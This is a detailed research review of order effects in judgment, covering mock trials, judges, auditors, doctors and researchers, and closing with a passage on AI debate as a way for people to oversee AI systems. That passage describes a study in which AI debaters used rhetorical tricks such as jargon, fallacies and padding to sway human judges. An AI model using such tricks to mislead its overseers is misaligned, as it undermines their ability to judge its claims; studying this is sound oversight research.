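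The eleven-to-one record also combines experiments that changed the order of witnesses with experiments that swapped the order of whole cases, and judgments made after every item with judgments made at the end. It counts every study equally, regardless of its sample size or how much the order changed the verdict.

The label "primacy" can also mislead. An article quoted in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation juror discussion leads to bias in jury deliberation* defines it as giving more weight to early information. That extra weight does not always help the side that supplied the information. If a plaintiff opens with a very weak case and jurors give it extra weight, they may notice the weakness and favour the defence. This would count as primacy under that definition, but a comparison of verdicts would show the side that went last doing better.

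Few of the results on either side have been directly replicated. On the recency side, the main repetitions are the halfway comparison in the theft case and Furnham's test of Anderson's result. The reviews by Spottswood and by Engel and colleagues, and the one in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, mention no direct replication of the experiments by Stone, Pennington, Insko, or Kassin and colleagues. Among the contrary results, only Imhoff and Nickolaus's was preregistered, and it found no order effect.

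There also appears to be no pooled estimate of the order effect for legal judgments. Imhoff and Nickolaus call Rosnow and Robinson's 1967 review a "meta-analytic integration", but the conclusion they quote from it lists variables that favor primacy or recency and gives no average effect size. A useful estimate would have to separate whole cases from single items, and judgments made after each item from judgments made at the end. It would also need the figures from experiments that found no effect, since those figures are the most likely to be missing.

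## Does judging step by step create the recency effect?

Giving a judgment after every item probably strengthens recency, but people can also show recency when they judge only once, at the end. The idea that judging step by step encourages recency comes from Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. The model gives a precise explanation of why the last item should count for more, and it might explain why some courtroom experiments have conflicting results.

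### How the model produces recency

The model treats a belief as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Each new item changes it like this:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

An item's value runs from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, which Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, compared with several rivals, the reference point is 0. Any item with a positive value then supports the claim, and any item with a negative value opposes it. The weight differs between the two:

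- for an opposing item, weight = α × old belief
- for a supporting item, weight = β × (1 − old belief)

Here α and β are a person's sensitivity to opposing and supporting evidence, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (responds fully). Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call the result a contrast or surprise effect, meaning that the stronger the current belief, the more an opposing item reduces it and the less a supporting item adds.

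Suppose someone with full sensitivity starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees one supporting and one opposing item, each of strength 0.5. The supporting item halves their remaining doubt, and the opposing item halves their current belief.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then opposing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Opposing, then supporting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

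Belief in the claim ends 25 percentage points higher when the supporting item comes last. The opposing item lowers belief by 37.5 points when it comes second, but by only 25 when it comes first, because there is less belief to lower.

With full sensitivity, the order difference equals the strength of one item multiplied by the strength of the other, whatever the starting belief. Two opposing items of strength 0.5 give a difference of 25 points (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), while two of strength 0.2 give only 4 points. If both items support the claim, their order doesn't matter, because removing half of the doubt and then a fifth of what remains leaves the same doubt as removing a fifth and then half.

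By the same arithmetic, recency grows as the cases get longer. If each side has four items of strength 0.2, its case removes 59% of the listener's existing doubt or belief (1 − 0.8⁴). The order difference is then 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35 points, compared with 4 points when each side has one such item. This assumes that the listener stays equally sensitive throughout, which Hogarth and Einhorn did not expect over a long series.

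Recency can also arise when people give too little weight to what they already believed. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* considers people who make this error but otherwise use Bayes' rule. If a person starts at even odds, receives two opposing items that each change the odds by a factor of three, and keeps only 80% of the earlier log-odds at each step, the side whose item comes last ends at about 55%. That is about 11 points higher than if its item had come first. Overrating or underrating all new evidence by the same factor on the log-odds scale would not produce an order effect.

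In both accounts, recency depends on people revising a belief repeatedly. Someone who keeps all the evidence in mind and weighs it once has no intermediate belief to revise too far or discount too heavily.

### One judgment at the end

In the model, people who respond only at the end of a sequence adjust their starting point once, using the remaining evidence as a whole. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* describes this as adjusting an initial anchor based on a series of evidence. The first item can serve as the anchor, and people might average the rest.

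Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees two supporting and two opposing items, all of strength 0.5. If the supporting items come first, the first one sets the anchor at 0.75. The other three (one for, two against) average −0.17, which lowers the belief to about 0.63. If the opposing items come first, the same steps lead to about 0.38. The supporting side therefore does 25 points worse when it goes last, which is a primacy effect. If the person instead updated after every item, the supporting side would do 56 points better when it goes last.

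Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy from only some end-of-sequence responses, though. They called a task simple if each item is a single piece of information on a reasonably familiar subject, and complex if the items contain a lot of information or the subject is unfamiliar. In a complex task, waiting to combine all the items at the end takes too much memory, so people update as they go even if nobody asks them to. In a long series, they become less sensitive to each new item, so the early evidence has more influence.

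| Material | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | recency | primacy |
| Short and complex | recency | recency |
| Long | a push towards primacy | a push towards primacy |

Most mock jury studies fall in the middle row, so the model predicts recency whichever way the experimenter collects the judgments. It predicts that judging step by step changes the direction of the order effect only for short, simple material. So if a study of a complex case finds recency only in step-by-step judgments, that is evidence against the model, though people often cite the model as the reason to expect this result.

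The middle row also makes the model harder to refute. If end-of-sequence responses to a short case show no recency, a defender can say the case was too simple. Without an independent measure of complexity, this defence is hard to assess.

### Tests of the model

Hogarth and Einhorn reported recency in complex tasks both when people made a judgment after each piece of evidence and when they made only one at the end. Other researchers soon tested their model on new material, including auditors' judgments in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990).

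The prediction about conflicting evidence was well supported. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) found significant recency when the items conflicted, and more recency when the items were further apart in value. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence did not remove the recency effect.

But when the same people judged several sequences, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were, whether or not they conflicted. This contradicts the simplest version of the model, in which two supporting items have the same effect in either order. It fits a version in which people compare each item with their current belief, so that each item pulls the belief towards its own value. Suppose one item suggests a probability of 90% and another 60%, and each moves a person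 halfway from their current belief to its value. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 65% if the stronger item comes first, and at 72.5% if it comes second. Both items support the claim, but the weaker one lowers the belief when it comes second, because the stronger one has already raised the belief to 70%.

*Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) reports that experience with feedback did remove recency. In a naval simulation, 140 undergraduates judged whether an aircraft was friendly from two clues, its route and its response to a warning, and gave a rating after each. Before training, the average rating was 50.8 out of 100 when the friendly clue came last and 41.9 when it came first. This 9-point recency effect disappeared after 108 training trials in which participants could learn the aircraft's true identity. Jurors rarely learn whether their verdicts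 were right, so they have little chance to correct themselves this way.

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of response with simple material comes from Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*. Eighty children, in groups with average ages of about 6 and 9, judged how good a child in a story had been, or how much treasure lay hidden in a city. They drew four cards, one at a time, each with a gold star or a black dot. Every child judged eight sequences after each card and then judged the same sequences with a single rating at the end. (Some of the older children did the two parts in reverse order, as a check on practice.)

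The children showed strong recency when they judged after every card and none when they judged once. Forgetting the early cards doesn't explain this difference, because it should have affected both kinds of judgment. Schlottmann also found that the latest card had extra influence only briefly, while a more stable belief built up from all the cards. The lack of recency in the single judgments fits the model, but the model also predicts primacy for such short and simple material, and none appeared.

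The recency effect does not always depend on judging step by step. *Save the last dance for me* reports that performers in the Eurovision Song Contest tended to get higher ratings the later they appeared, whether the judges scored each act immediately or waited until the end. This task differs from judging two opposing cases because each act gets its own score and the judges do not have to maintain one belief throughout.

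Opposing cases are also difficult for the model because each side chooses what to show. Barnett and colleagues studied this with a game about five hidden sticks. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, the other if the judge decides it is below, and each may reveal one stick. In the model's simplest version, a 6-inch stick from the "longer" contestant should slightly raise the judge's belief that the sticks are long. But among the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, weak evidence lowered belief in the contestant's claim to about 35 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. Among the other 238, belief stayed at about 50.

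On a measure of fit where lower is better, the simplest version scored 58, a version with an adjustable reference point scored −13, and the best model of how people reason about a speaker's motives scored −16. The last two are too close to tell apart, with standard errors of about 9 or 10 on each score. So judges of a contest may compare each item with what they expected that side to produce. If so, a weak case can hurt its own side whether it comes first or second, and a simple calculation of the recency effect will be wrong.

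### A murder case judged in two ways

Qiao and Lagnado compared both kinds of response in a single legal task loosely based on the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury wrongly convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. Participants read a factual summary and then four pieces of evidence from each side, with either the prosecution or the defence first.

In Study 1, 81 people judged after every piece of evidence. Another 78 judged only twice, once after each side's complete set of evidence. Each judgment included a probability of guilt and a verdict. Study 2, with 93 people in the analysis, combined the two methods. Participants judged the first side piece by piece, then saw all of the second side's evidence together and judged once.

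| How participants judged | Average guilt estimate, prosecution last | Average guilt estimate, prosecution first | Order difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, after every piece | 67% | 48% | +19 points (±10) |
| Study 1, after each side | about 55% | 50% | about +5 points (±10) |
| Study 2, first side by piece, second side as a set | 60.7% | 55.4% | +5 points (±10) |

The margins of error and the second row's order difference follow from the published test statistics. Only the 19-point difference is statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for the other two. Order was also significantly associated with verdict only among people who judged after every piece of evidence. If those people were about evenly divided overall, conviction rates differed by roughly 28 percentage points between the two orders.

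Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises only when people process the *latest* evidence step by step. They tested this in Study 2, where judging the first side piece by piece did not produce a significant order effect. They did not test the opposite combination, in which people judge the first side as a set and the second piece by piece. If their explanation is right, that combination should produce strong recency.

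The evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests. In Study 1, the order differences for the two methods were 19 and 5 points, a gap of 14 points with a margin of about ±15. The interaction between order, response method and stage was significant (p = 0.005), but that test includes the judgments made halfway through, after people had seen only one side. It therefore mainly shows that people who judged every piece changed their judgments more between the halfway point and the end. It does not show by itself that the method changed the order effect on the final judgment.

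Adding the Study 2 participants to those who judged after each side narrows the margin of error on the 14-point gap to about ±12. This is moderate evidence that step-by-step judging increases the recency effect, although the comparison combines people from two separate experiments. A single experiment would need about 90 people in each of four groups, or 360 in all, to detect a 14-point gap with 80% power.

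### Did people update too much?

Qiao and Lagnado also checked each person's judgments against Bayes' rule, using that person's own estimates, given at every stage, of how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Suppose someone's last estimate of guilt was 60%, and they think the next item is 80% likely if she is guilty and 40% likely if she is innocent. The item is twice as likely if she is guilty, so it should double the odds of guilt from 1.5 to 3, making their new estimate 75%.

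People who judged every piece came fairly close to these predictions. No single stage showed a significant gap, though the average difference between observed and predicted ratings across all stages was significant. Consistent use of Bayes' rule would produce no order effect, but one could still arise here because each prediction started from the person's previous rating and so tested only one step at a time. If people moved two points too far on each of the last four items, each error would be hard to notice, but together the errors would add 8 points to the side that went last. People may also have rated the same evidence as stronger when it came later.

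The larger gaps appeared when people judged a whole set at once. In Study 1, people who saw the defence's set last put guilt at 50% on average, while their answers implied 63%. In Study 2, the figures were 55% and 70%. When the prosecution's set came last in Study 2, people put guilt at 61% and their answers implied 49%, but this gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.067).

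In Study 2, both groups moved further towards the last side than their stated views of the evidence justified. If they had followed those views exactly, the *first* side would have had an advantage of about 21 points. The small order difference in the final ratings therefore does not mean that people weighed the evidence correctly.

It may mean their stated views were unreliable. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that it is much harder to estimate how likely four facts together would be if the defendant were innocent than to do so for one fact. They also suggest that answering these questions may have made people judge more carefully, so jurors who aren't asked them might show a different order effect.

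### Do people build a story instead?

Qiao and Lagnado prefer to explain the missing order effect with the story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. (A different Pennington found primacy in 1982.) In this account, jurors arrange the evidence into a causal story about what happened, rather than keeping a running score, and then look for the verdict that best fits the story. They accept a story more readily if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible rival.

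Someone who builds a story from the complete evidence can arrange the facts in the order the events happened, regardless of when each fact was presented. Swapping the prosecution's and defence's cases should then make little difference. Asking for a probability after every piece of evidence might interrupt the story-building and encourage people to update a running estimate instead.

The story model can also explain why people's ratings differed from their Bayesian predictions, since people may forget or play down facts that do not fit their story. But it explains these departures from Bayes' rule better than it explains the shift towards the side presented last. Qiao and Lagnado did not ask participants what they thought had happened, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that anyone built a story.

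The group that judged after each side also gave a probability and a verdict halfway through. In the belief-adjustment model, this was a two-step task with each set of evidence as one large item, so the group should still have shown recency. An order difference of 5 points, with a margin of 10, is compatible with a modest recency effect or none.

An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with the story model. In Kerstholt and Jackson's 1998 study of judicial decision making, which Engel and colleagues summarise, some participants estimated the probability of guilt after each piece of evidence and others only once, at the end. The first group showed a recency effect in all conditions, but the second showed it only when they had received background information.

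On the story account, background information should make order matter less, because it should make a story easier to build. It might have increased recency by giving people more to remember, as the belief-adjustment model would suggest, or by helping them form an opinion early and revise it as they read. Qiao and Lagnado gave everyone a case summary, which is a kind of background information, but found no significant order effect in the corresponding group.

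### Recency with only one judgment

The theft case is the main evidence against the claim that step-by-step judging creates recency, because the side that came last had a clear advantage even among participants who judged only once. Charman and colleagues also found recency when participants responded at the end of the sequence, as did Costabile and Klein.

Sample size explains part of the apparent conflict. Across Qiao and Lagnado's two groups that judged the last side as a set, order changed guilt estimates by an average of about 5 points (margin about ±7). In the second theft study, the difference was about 13 points (margin about ±7). The 8-point gap between these results has a margin of ±10, so the true effects could be the same. Qiao and Lagnado's results are compatible with anything from a small primacy effect to a recency effect of 12 points. A 12-point effect is a d of about 0.5,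 which would shift verdicts by about 22 points in an evenly divided jury pool.

The cases differed too. The theft case set a near-certain eyewitness against a strong alibi, and both the belief-adjustment model and Tubbs and colleagues' results suggest that recency grows when the items of evidence are further apart. The theft session took about 45 minutes, including questionnaires, and Qiao and Lagnado's took 9 minutes. A longer and more demanding task may have led people to update as they read, as Hogarth and Einhorn expected in complex cases. Qiao and Lagnado accept that their case may not have been complex enough to make people do this.

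How people received the evidence may matter more than either of these differences. People received it in pieces in the theft studies and in Qiao and Lagnado's step-by-step group, but Qiao and Lagnado's groups that judged a whole set received its four items together and could compare them before answering. So the experiment changed both how people received the evidence and how often they judged it. If receiving evidence in pieces causes recency, that would explain both the strong effect in the step-by-step group and the effect in the theft case, where people received the evidence in pieces but judged it once.

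The children in Schlottmann's study are a counterexample, since they also saw the cards one at a time but showed no recency in their single judgments. But remembering how many of four cards had gold stars is much easier than remembering ten items of evidence about a theft. Receiving evidence in pieces may cause recency only when there is too much of it to remember.

The preregistered homeopathy experiment is the clearest evidence that an extra judgment can matter by itself, because recency appeared only when participants gave a rating between the texts. The provisional verdict in the theft case had no such effect. To test whether judging after every piece of evidence causes recency in a legal case, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same evidence one piece at a time, without letting them go back, and vary only how often they judge it.

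## Are professionals less affected than lay people?

Professionals may be somewhat less affected in tasks they know well, but expertise does not reliably remove order effects. Court judges, prosecutors, auditors, family doctors and academic psychologists have each shown recency in at least one experiment. Few experimenters have tested professionals and lay people on the same material, and their results conflict on which group is less affected.

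### Swiss criminal judges

Enescu and Kuhn sent a 20-minute film of an invented trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland and asked for a verdict. The defendant is accused of hitting a motorcyclist and driving off. A forensic expert for the prosecution says paint from his car matches paint on the motorcycle. A friend gives him an alibi, and a teacher who does not know him saw a car of a different colour. The researchers filmed the three witnesses in all six possible orders.

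Only 208 judges (11%) replied, and 207 of them gave a verdict. Kuhn and Enescu (2007) give the counts for each order in *Sentencing*, their report to the Swiss National Science Foundation.

| Order of witnesses | Convictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, friend, eyewitness | 7 of 42 | 17% |
| Friend, expert, eyewitness | 0 of 35 | 0% |
| Friend, eyewitness, expert | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Expert, eyewitness, friend | 8 of 32 | 25% |
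| Eyewitness, expert, friend | 10 of 41 | 24% |
| Eyewitness, friend, expert | 5 of 33 | 15% |

Judges convicted 9% of the time when the eyewitness came last, 25% when second and 20% when first (p = 0.04). The 11-point gap between first and last has a margin of error of about 11 points and corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.5. Enescu and Kuhn conclude that these judges showed a recency effect.

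That conclusion depends heavily on the 35 judges in the second row, none of whom convicted. In the other version that ended with the eyewitness, the conviction rate was 17%, the same as in the whole sample. The friend's position tended to have the opposite effect, as 10% of judges convicted when the friend came first and 25% when the friend came last (p = 0.09). Several judges suspected that the defendant had persuaded the friend to lie, so ending with the friend may have hurt the defence. The researchers also tested each witness's position separately, and one p-value of 0.04 in three tests is not strong evidence.

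The expert's position is more relevant to two opposing cases because the expert was the prosecution's only witness, so moving the expert from first to last swaps the order of the two sides' evidence. Judges convicted 20% of the time when the expert came first and 19% when the expert came last, a difference of −1 percentage point with a margin of about ±14. The plausible range for d is about −0.5 to +0.45. The study therefore found a recency effect for one defence witness but no sign of an advantage for the side whose evidence came last. However, every version of the trial began with the charges and ended with the defendant repeating his alibi, which may have weakened any effect of witness order.

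### What the missing replies could change

A low response rate does not by itself bias a comparison between orders. If the judges who replied were unusually lenient, but equally so in all six groups, the comparison would still be fair. The number of judges who replied ranged from 24 to 42 per group, which is no more variation than we would expect by chance.

However, a few missing replies could have changed the result. About 270 judges who received the version that produced no convictions did not reply. If five of them had replied and convicted, the effect of the eyewitness's position would have been far from significant (p ≈ 0.3), although this assumption is deliberately unfavourable. Kuhn and Enescu had expected 30% to 40% of judges to reply. At 35%, the margin of error on the 11-point gap would have been about ±6 points instead of ±11.

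The judges who took part may also have been unusual. In *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?* (2008), Kuhn, Enescu, Capus and Mack argue that the findings apply to Swiss judges in general because those who replied matched the population by canton and region. But they could still have differed from other judges in interest or available time. The researchers suspect that judges were too busy to take part, since the film arrived at the end of the year, just before a major change in sentencing law. If busy people are more prone to recency, the study would underestimate the effect.

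The film study has two further limitations as evidence about expertise. Every judge in a court received the same version, so some of the differences between orders may be differences between courts. About half of those who replied were lay judges, who sit in court without legal training. They convicted more often than the trained judges, but there were only 36 convictions in total, too few to usefully compare order effects in the two groups.

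Experts who reviewed the project also objected that real Swiss judges read the case file before the trial. The judges may therefore have formed an opinion before the first witness speaks, which could reduce recency or produce primacy.

### Lawyers and lay people with the same cases

*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, compares professionals and lay people directly. Judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal background read summaries of six real criminal cases. Each summary had one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated guilt from 1 to 10. The table converts the results to a 100-point scale, and positive numbers again mean recency.

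| Group | People | Order difference in guilt ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40 | +14 points |
| Prosecutors | 18 | +12 points |
| Defence attorneys | 22 | +8 points |
| Lay people | 40 | +21 points |

Recency was clear overall (p < 0.001). The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.073), and Wojciechowski and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence that any group was less biased. But all three legal groups had smaller effects than the lay people. Their average order difference was about 12 points, 9 fewer than the lay people's, and the published statistics imply a margin of roughly ±8 points on that gap. This comparison is only suggestive because nobody chose it in advance. Still, the data fit a modest benefit of legal training at least as well as no benefit, though they do not fit training removing the effect.

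The gap for judges alone is 7 points, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. If final ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, as the ratings of the first part did, the judges' order effect would be about d = 0.6, close to that of the lay participants in the theft case.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also varied whether people rated guilt after the first part. When they did, their final rating moved further towards the second part (p = 0.004). This comparison is useful for studying step-by-step responses because everyone received the evidence in the same two pieces and only the number of ratings changed. In a follow-up, psychology students judged the cases in two sessions three weeks apart. Recency appeared in both sessions, but the influence of the extra rating appeared only in the first.

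The professionals read their booklets at home, so the researchers could not check that they read the parts in the intended order. Reading them out of order would probably have weakened the order effect. Most of the lawyers came from the first author's professional network, and the lay people were that author's colleagues and acquaintances, so neither group is a random sample.

### Auditors and doctors

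Auditors are the most studied profession in this field. They check companies' accounts, and the evidence usually reaches them one item at a time. Many experiments use a going-concern judgment, in which the auditor estimates how likely a company is to stay in business.

In *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel reported four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Order made no significant difference when all the evidence was favourable or all of it was unfavourable. When the evidence was mixed, the results depended on the amount of evidence and the way auditors responded:

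| Mixed evidence | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two items | recency | no significant effect |
| Four items | recency | recency |

One plausible explanation is that auditors can hold two items in mind and weigh them together, but with four they update their judgment as they read. However, if the researchers divided the auditors evenly, each combination of order and response method had only about 16 people. A comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1 or larger, so the empty cell in the table is compatible with a substantial recency effect.

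Experience within the profession seems to reduce order effects in some studies. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors. In a 1993 experiment by Jane Kennedy, auditors who gave one going-concern judgment at the end showed no recency, while MBA students unfamiliar with the task did. The belief-adjustment model can explain this, because it treats a task as simpler for people who know it well.

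However, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) cites four studies in which experience or knowledge failed to reduce recency and two in which it made recency worse. It also describes an experiment by Arnold and colleagues (2000) in which experience did not help auditors who had a lot of information to process. Experience may therefore protect against recency only when the amount of evidence is manageable. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, 2005) notes that most researchers tested one variable at a time, which makes it hard to know how experience and the amount of evidence interact.

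Some of the recency in auditors' judgments may also be reasonable. Suppose a company loses its largest customer and then secures a new loan. Its prospects are probably better than if it had secured the loan first and then lost the customer. An auditor who reads these two facts without dates may assume they happened in the order given, and would then be right to give the later one more weight.

*“Order Effects” Revisited* (2006) added dates to the evidence that auditors judged. When the order of presentation matched the dates, auditors showed about as much recency as they did with undated evidence. When the researchers varied the dates and the order of presentation separately, auditors took account of the dates and recency fell significantly. Auditors may therefore have assumed that undated evidence was presented in chronological order. This explanation doesn't apply well to trials, where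 the point at which an alibi witness testifies is unrelated to when the crime took place.

The evidence on doctors is also mixed. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Bergus and colleagues in which family physicians showed recency when making a diagnosis. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) revisited that line of research, laid out the information differently and found no order effect. They suggest the results may differ partly because the earlier researchers asked for an initial judgment, so the disagreement may have as much to do with step-by-step responses as with doctors.

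### Researchers and a failed replication

Academic psychologists showed one of the largest recency effects in any experiment covered so far. In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues (2018) asked 298 academics and 365 first-year psychology students to judge a new treatment for panic attacks. Participants read about two conflicting studies, one with 40 patients that found a benefit (p = 0.02) and one with 200 patients that found none. They rated their belief in the treatment on a 9-point scale after each study.

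Ernst and colleagues preregistered a prediction of primacy, expecting people to hold on to a small positive study even after a larger one contradicted it. Instead, belief in the treatment ended lower when the positive study came first. This recency effect had a d of 1.07 among academics (95% interval 0.82 to 1.32) and 0.85 among students (0.64 to 1.06). On the verdict scale, these correspond to about 45 and 37 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

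Academics were no better than first-year students at avoiding recency, and may have been slightly worse, even though they interpret conflicting studies for a living. This suggests that familiarity with a task isn't enough to prevent recency.

But the two orders did not carry quite the same information. A small positive first study has a fair chance of being a fluke because of selective publication, which affects a positive replication by another group less. A sensible reader might therefore trust the treatment less when the positive study came first, even with identical numbers.

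The pattern of ratings partly supports this interpretation. Among academics, the positive study raised belief by about the same amount whether it came first or second (a difference of d = 0.07, well within the margin of error). The negative study lowered belief much more when it came second, as a failed replication, than when it came first (d = 0.92). If academics had given extra weight to whatever they read last, the positive study should also have had a larger effect when it came second. Ernst and colleagues suggest that psychology's recent history of failed replications has made researchers especially sensitive to them.

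The students' pattern was closer to ordinary recency. A failed study affected them more when it came second, as a replication, than when it came first (d = 0.58), and a positive study also seemed to count somewhat more when it came second (d = 0.27). The academics' larger total effect does not necessarily mean a larger bias, because some of it may come from knowledge the students lacked.

The task was also quick and encouraged step-by-step judgment. One academic commented that researchers normally take more time to understand results, "not 90 seconds". The experiment is good evidence about first reactions to a pair of studies, but weaker evidence about the conclusions researchers reach when they write a review.

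### Accountability and self-review

In these experiments, accountability means that people expect to justify their judgment to someone else. It reduced recency among the MBA students in Kennedy's 1993 work. Kennedy's summary, *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation*, describes recency as eliminated, while Pietsch and Messier describe it as reduced. "Eliminated" may mean only that the remaining effect was not significant.

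Kennedy distinguished between biases caused by too little effort and biases caused by the way people use what they know. Accountability can make people try harder, but it can't give them better information or a better memory. It should therefore reduce recency but not, for example, the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside something you know. The experiments supported both predictions.

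Accountability led to less recency rather than to primacy, which fits Hovland's view of careful thinking better than Haugtvedt and Wegener's.

Kennedy suspected that the auditors showed no recency because they are used to defending their decisions at work and carried the habit into the experiment. If so, their apparent advantage may come from accountability rather than expertise. Comparing auditors with MBA students can't separate the two explanations, because the groups differ in both expertise and accountability. In a later experiment with professional regulators and students, accountability also improved the regulators' judgments, and the regulators showed no recency.

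People can reduce order effects on their own through self-review, which means going back over a judgment before making it final. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found recency in the going-concern judgments of staff auditors, whose work feeds into the decisions of more senior colleagues. A simple self-review procedure eliminated the recency and made auditors less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment of the company.

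Messier and Tubbs also tested whether experience helps when an auditor reviews a subordinate's judgment that already contains a recency effect. They found only weak evidence that it does. A reviewer who starts from a biased conclusion may not reconsider all the evidence behind it.

Ernst and colleagues recommend a mental version of self-review that their coauthor Andrew Gelman had proposed earlier. Readers imagine that the two studies appeared in the opposite order and ask whether they would reach the same conclusion. This takes almost no effort, but the experiment did not test whether it works, and imagining the other order may be much less effective than seeing it.

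These remedies all require effort, so they may fail when people are rushed. Pietsch and Messier suggest that a moderate deadline could reduce recency by making auditors concentrate, while a severe one could increase it by forcing them to revise their judgment after each item. As of their 2017 review, nobody had tested how time pressure changes order effects.

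## What order effects have been measured in AI debates?

In the most detailed test with human judges, a side in an AI debate did about 22 percentage points better when it spoke first than when it spoke second. However, each case appeared in only one speaking order, so the gap may come from the cases rather than the order. Most mock trials showed an advantage for speaking second. Some AI models acting as judges favour the first position, some slightly favour the second and some have almost no preference.

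Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The debaters are equally capable, and the judge might not be able to settle the question alone. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, so honest arguments would usually win. Developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters, but if verdicts also depend on speaking order, the training partly rewards debaters for when they speak.

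A debater who argues last can make bolder claims, knowing that no reply is coming. Developers can choose the order at random so that neither side gains on average, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends measuring the effect anyway, as a check on whether a debate is leading the judge to the truth. If a judge thinks a claim is 70% likely when one side argues last and 50% likely when the other does, at least one of those estimates must be wrong by 10 points or more. The paper's rule of thumb is that a debate is "probably far from truth-promoting" if reversing the order makes a significant difference.

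### A first-speaker advantage in detective debates

In the test of rhetorical tricks mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known solution. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them about the case.

Each debate had six turns. In the first two, each debater retold the case using facts that suited its side. The next two turns contained the accusations, and the last two contained the rebuttals. Participants had to open the turns in order and wait for a short countdown on each, but they could go back to earlier turns before deciding. They gave one verdict at the end and earned a $0.50 bonus if they identified the culprit.

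In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, a logical fallacy, extra length or repeated appeals to an early fact. The other four debates, one for each story, had no tricks. The table shows how often participants chose the culprit. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Debates | Participants | Culprit's side first | Culprit's side second | Order difference | Cohen's d |
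|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 | 369 | 63% | 41% | −21.5 points | −0.5 |
| Four without tricks | 72 | 75% | 32% | −42.5 points | −1.0 |
| 64 with tricks | 297 | 60% | 43% | −16.5 points | −0.4 |

The odds ratio for speaking second rather than first was 0.42 overall (95% interval 0.27 to 0.63) and 0.16 in the debates without tricks (0.06 to 0.45). The overall effect is about as large as the recency effect in the theft case, but it favors the first speaker. The effect looks larger in the debates without tricks, but that estimate is based on only four texts.

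The first speaker won 61% of all verdicts. In the debates with tricks, the first speaker won 58% and the side using a trick won 59%, so speaking first appeared to help about as much as a trick. A side that used a trick won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, as if the trick had cancelled out the other side's advantage from speaking first.

### Speaking order or easier stories?

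In Liu and colleagues' study, the culprit's side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but the order was fixed within each story. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore also means comparing the quarterback and necklace stories with the briefcase and trophy stories. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that they balanced the speaking order and could therefore estimate its effect "without confounding".

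Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy varied greatly from story to story. The first speaker's share in the table equals accuracy when the culprit's side spoke first, and 100% minus accuracy when it spoke second.

| Story | Culprit's side spoke | Chose the culprit | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | first | 72% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | first | 66% | 66% |
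| Missing briefcase | second | 29% | 71% |
| Stolen trophy | second | 51% | 49% |

The published p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if the 369 participants were independent tests of speaking order. But everyone who judged a given story heard the same side first, so there were only four arrangements to compare. If we treat each story as one observation, the first speaker won 64.5% on average, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 82% (t ≈ 2.7 on 3 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.07). The order difference could therefore be anywhere from +5 to −63 points, where negative values favor the first speaker. Liu and colleagues do not report these results, which are calculated from their published figures.

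A simpler calculation gives weaker evidence of an order effect. If order had no effect and the researchers had chosen at random which two stories started with the culprit's side, there would be a one-in-six chance that those two had the highest accuracy.

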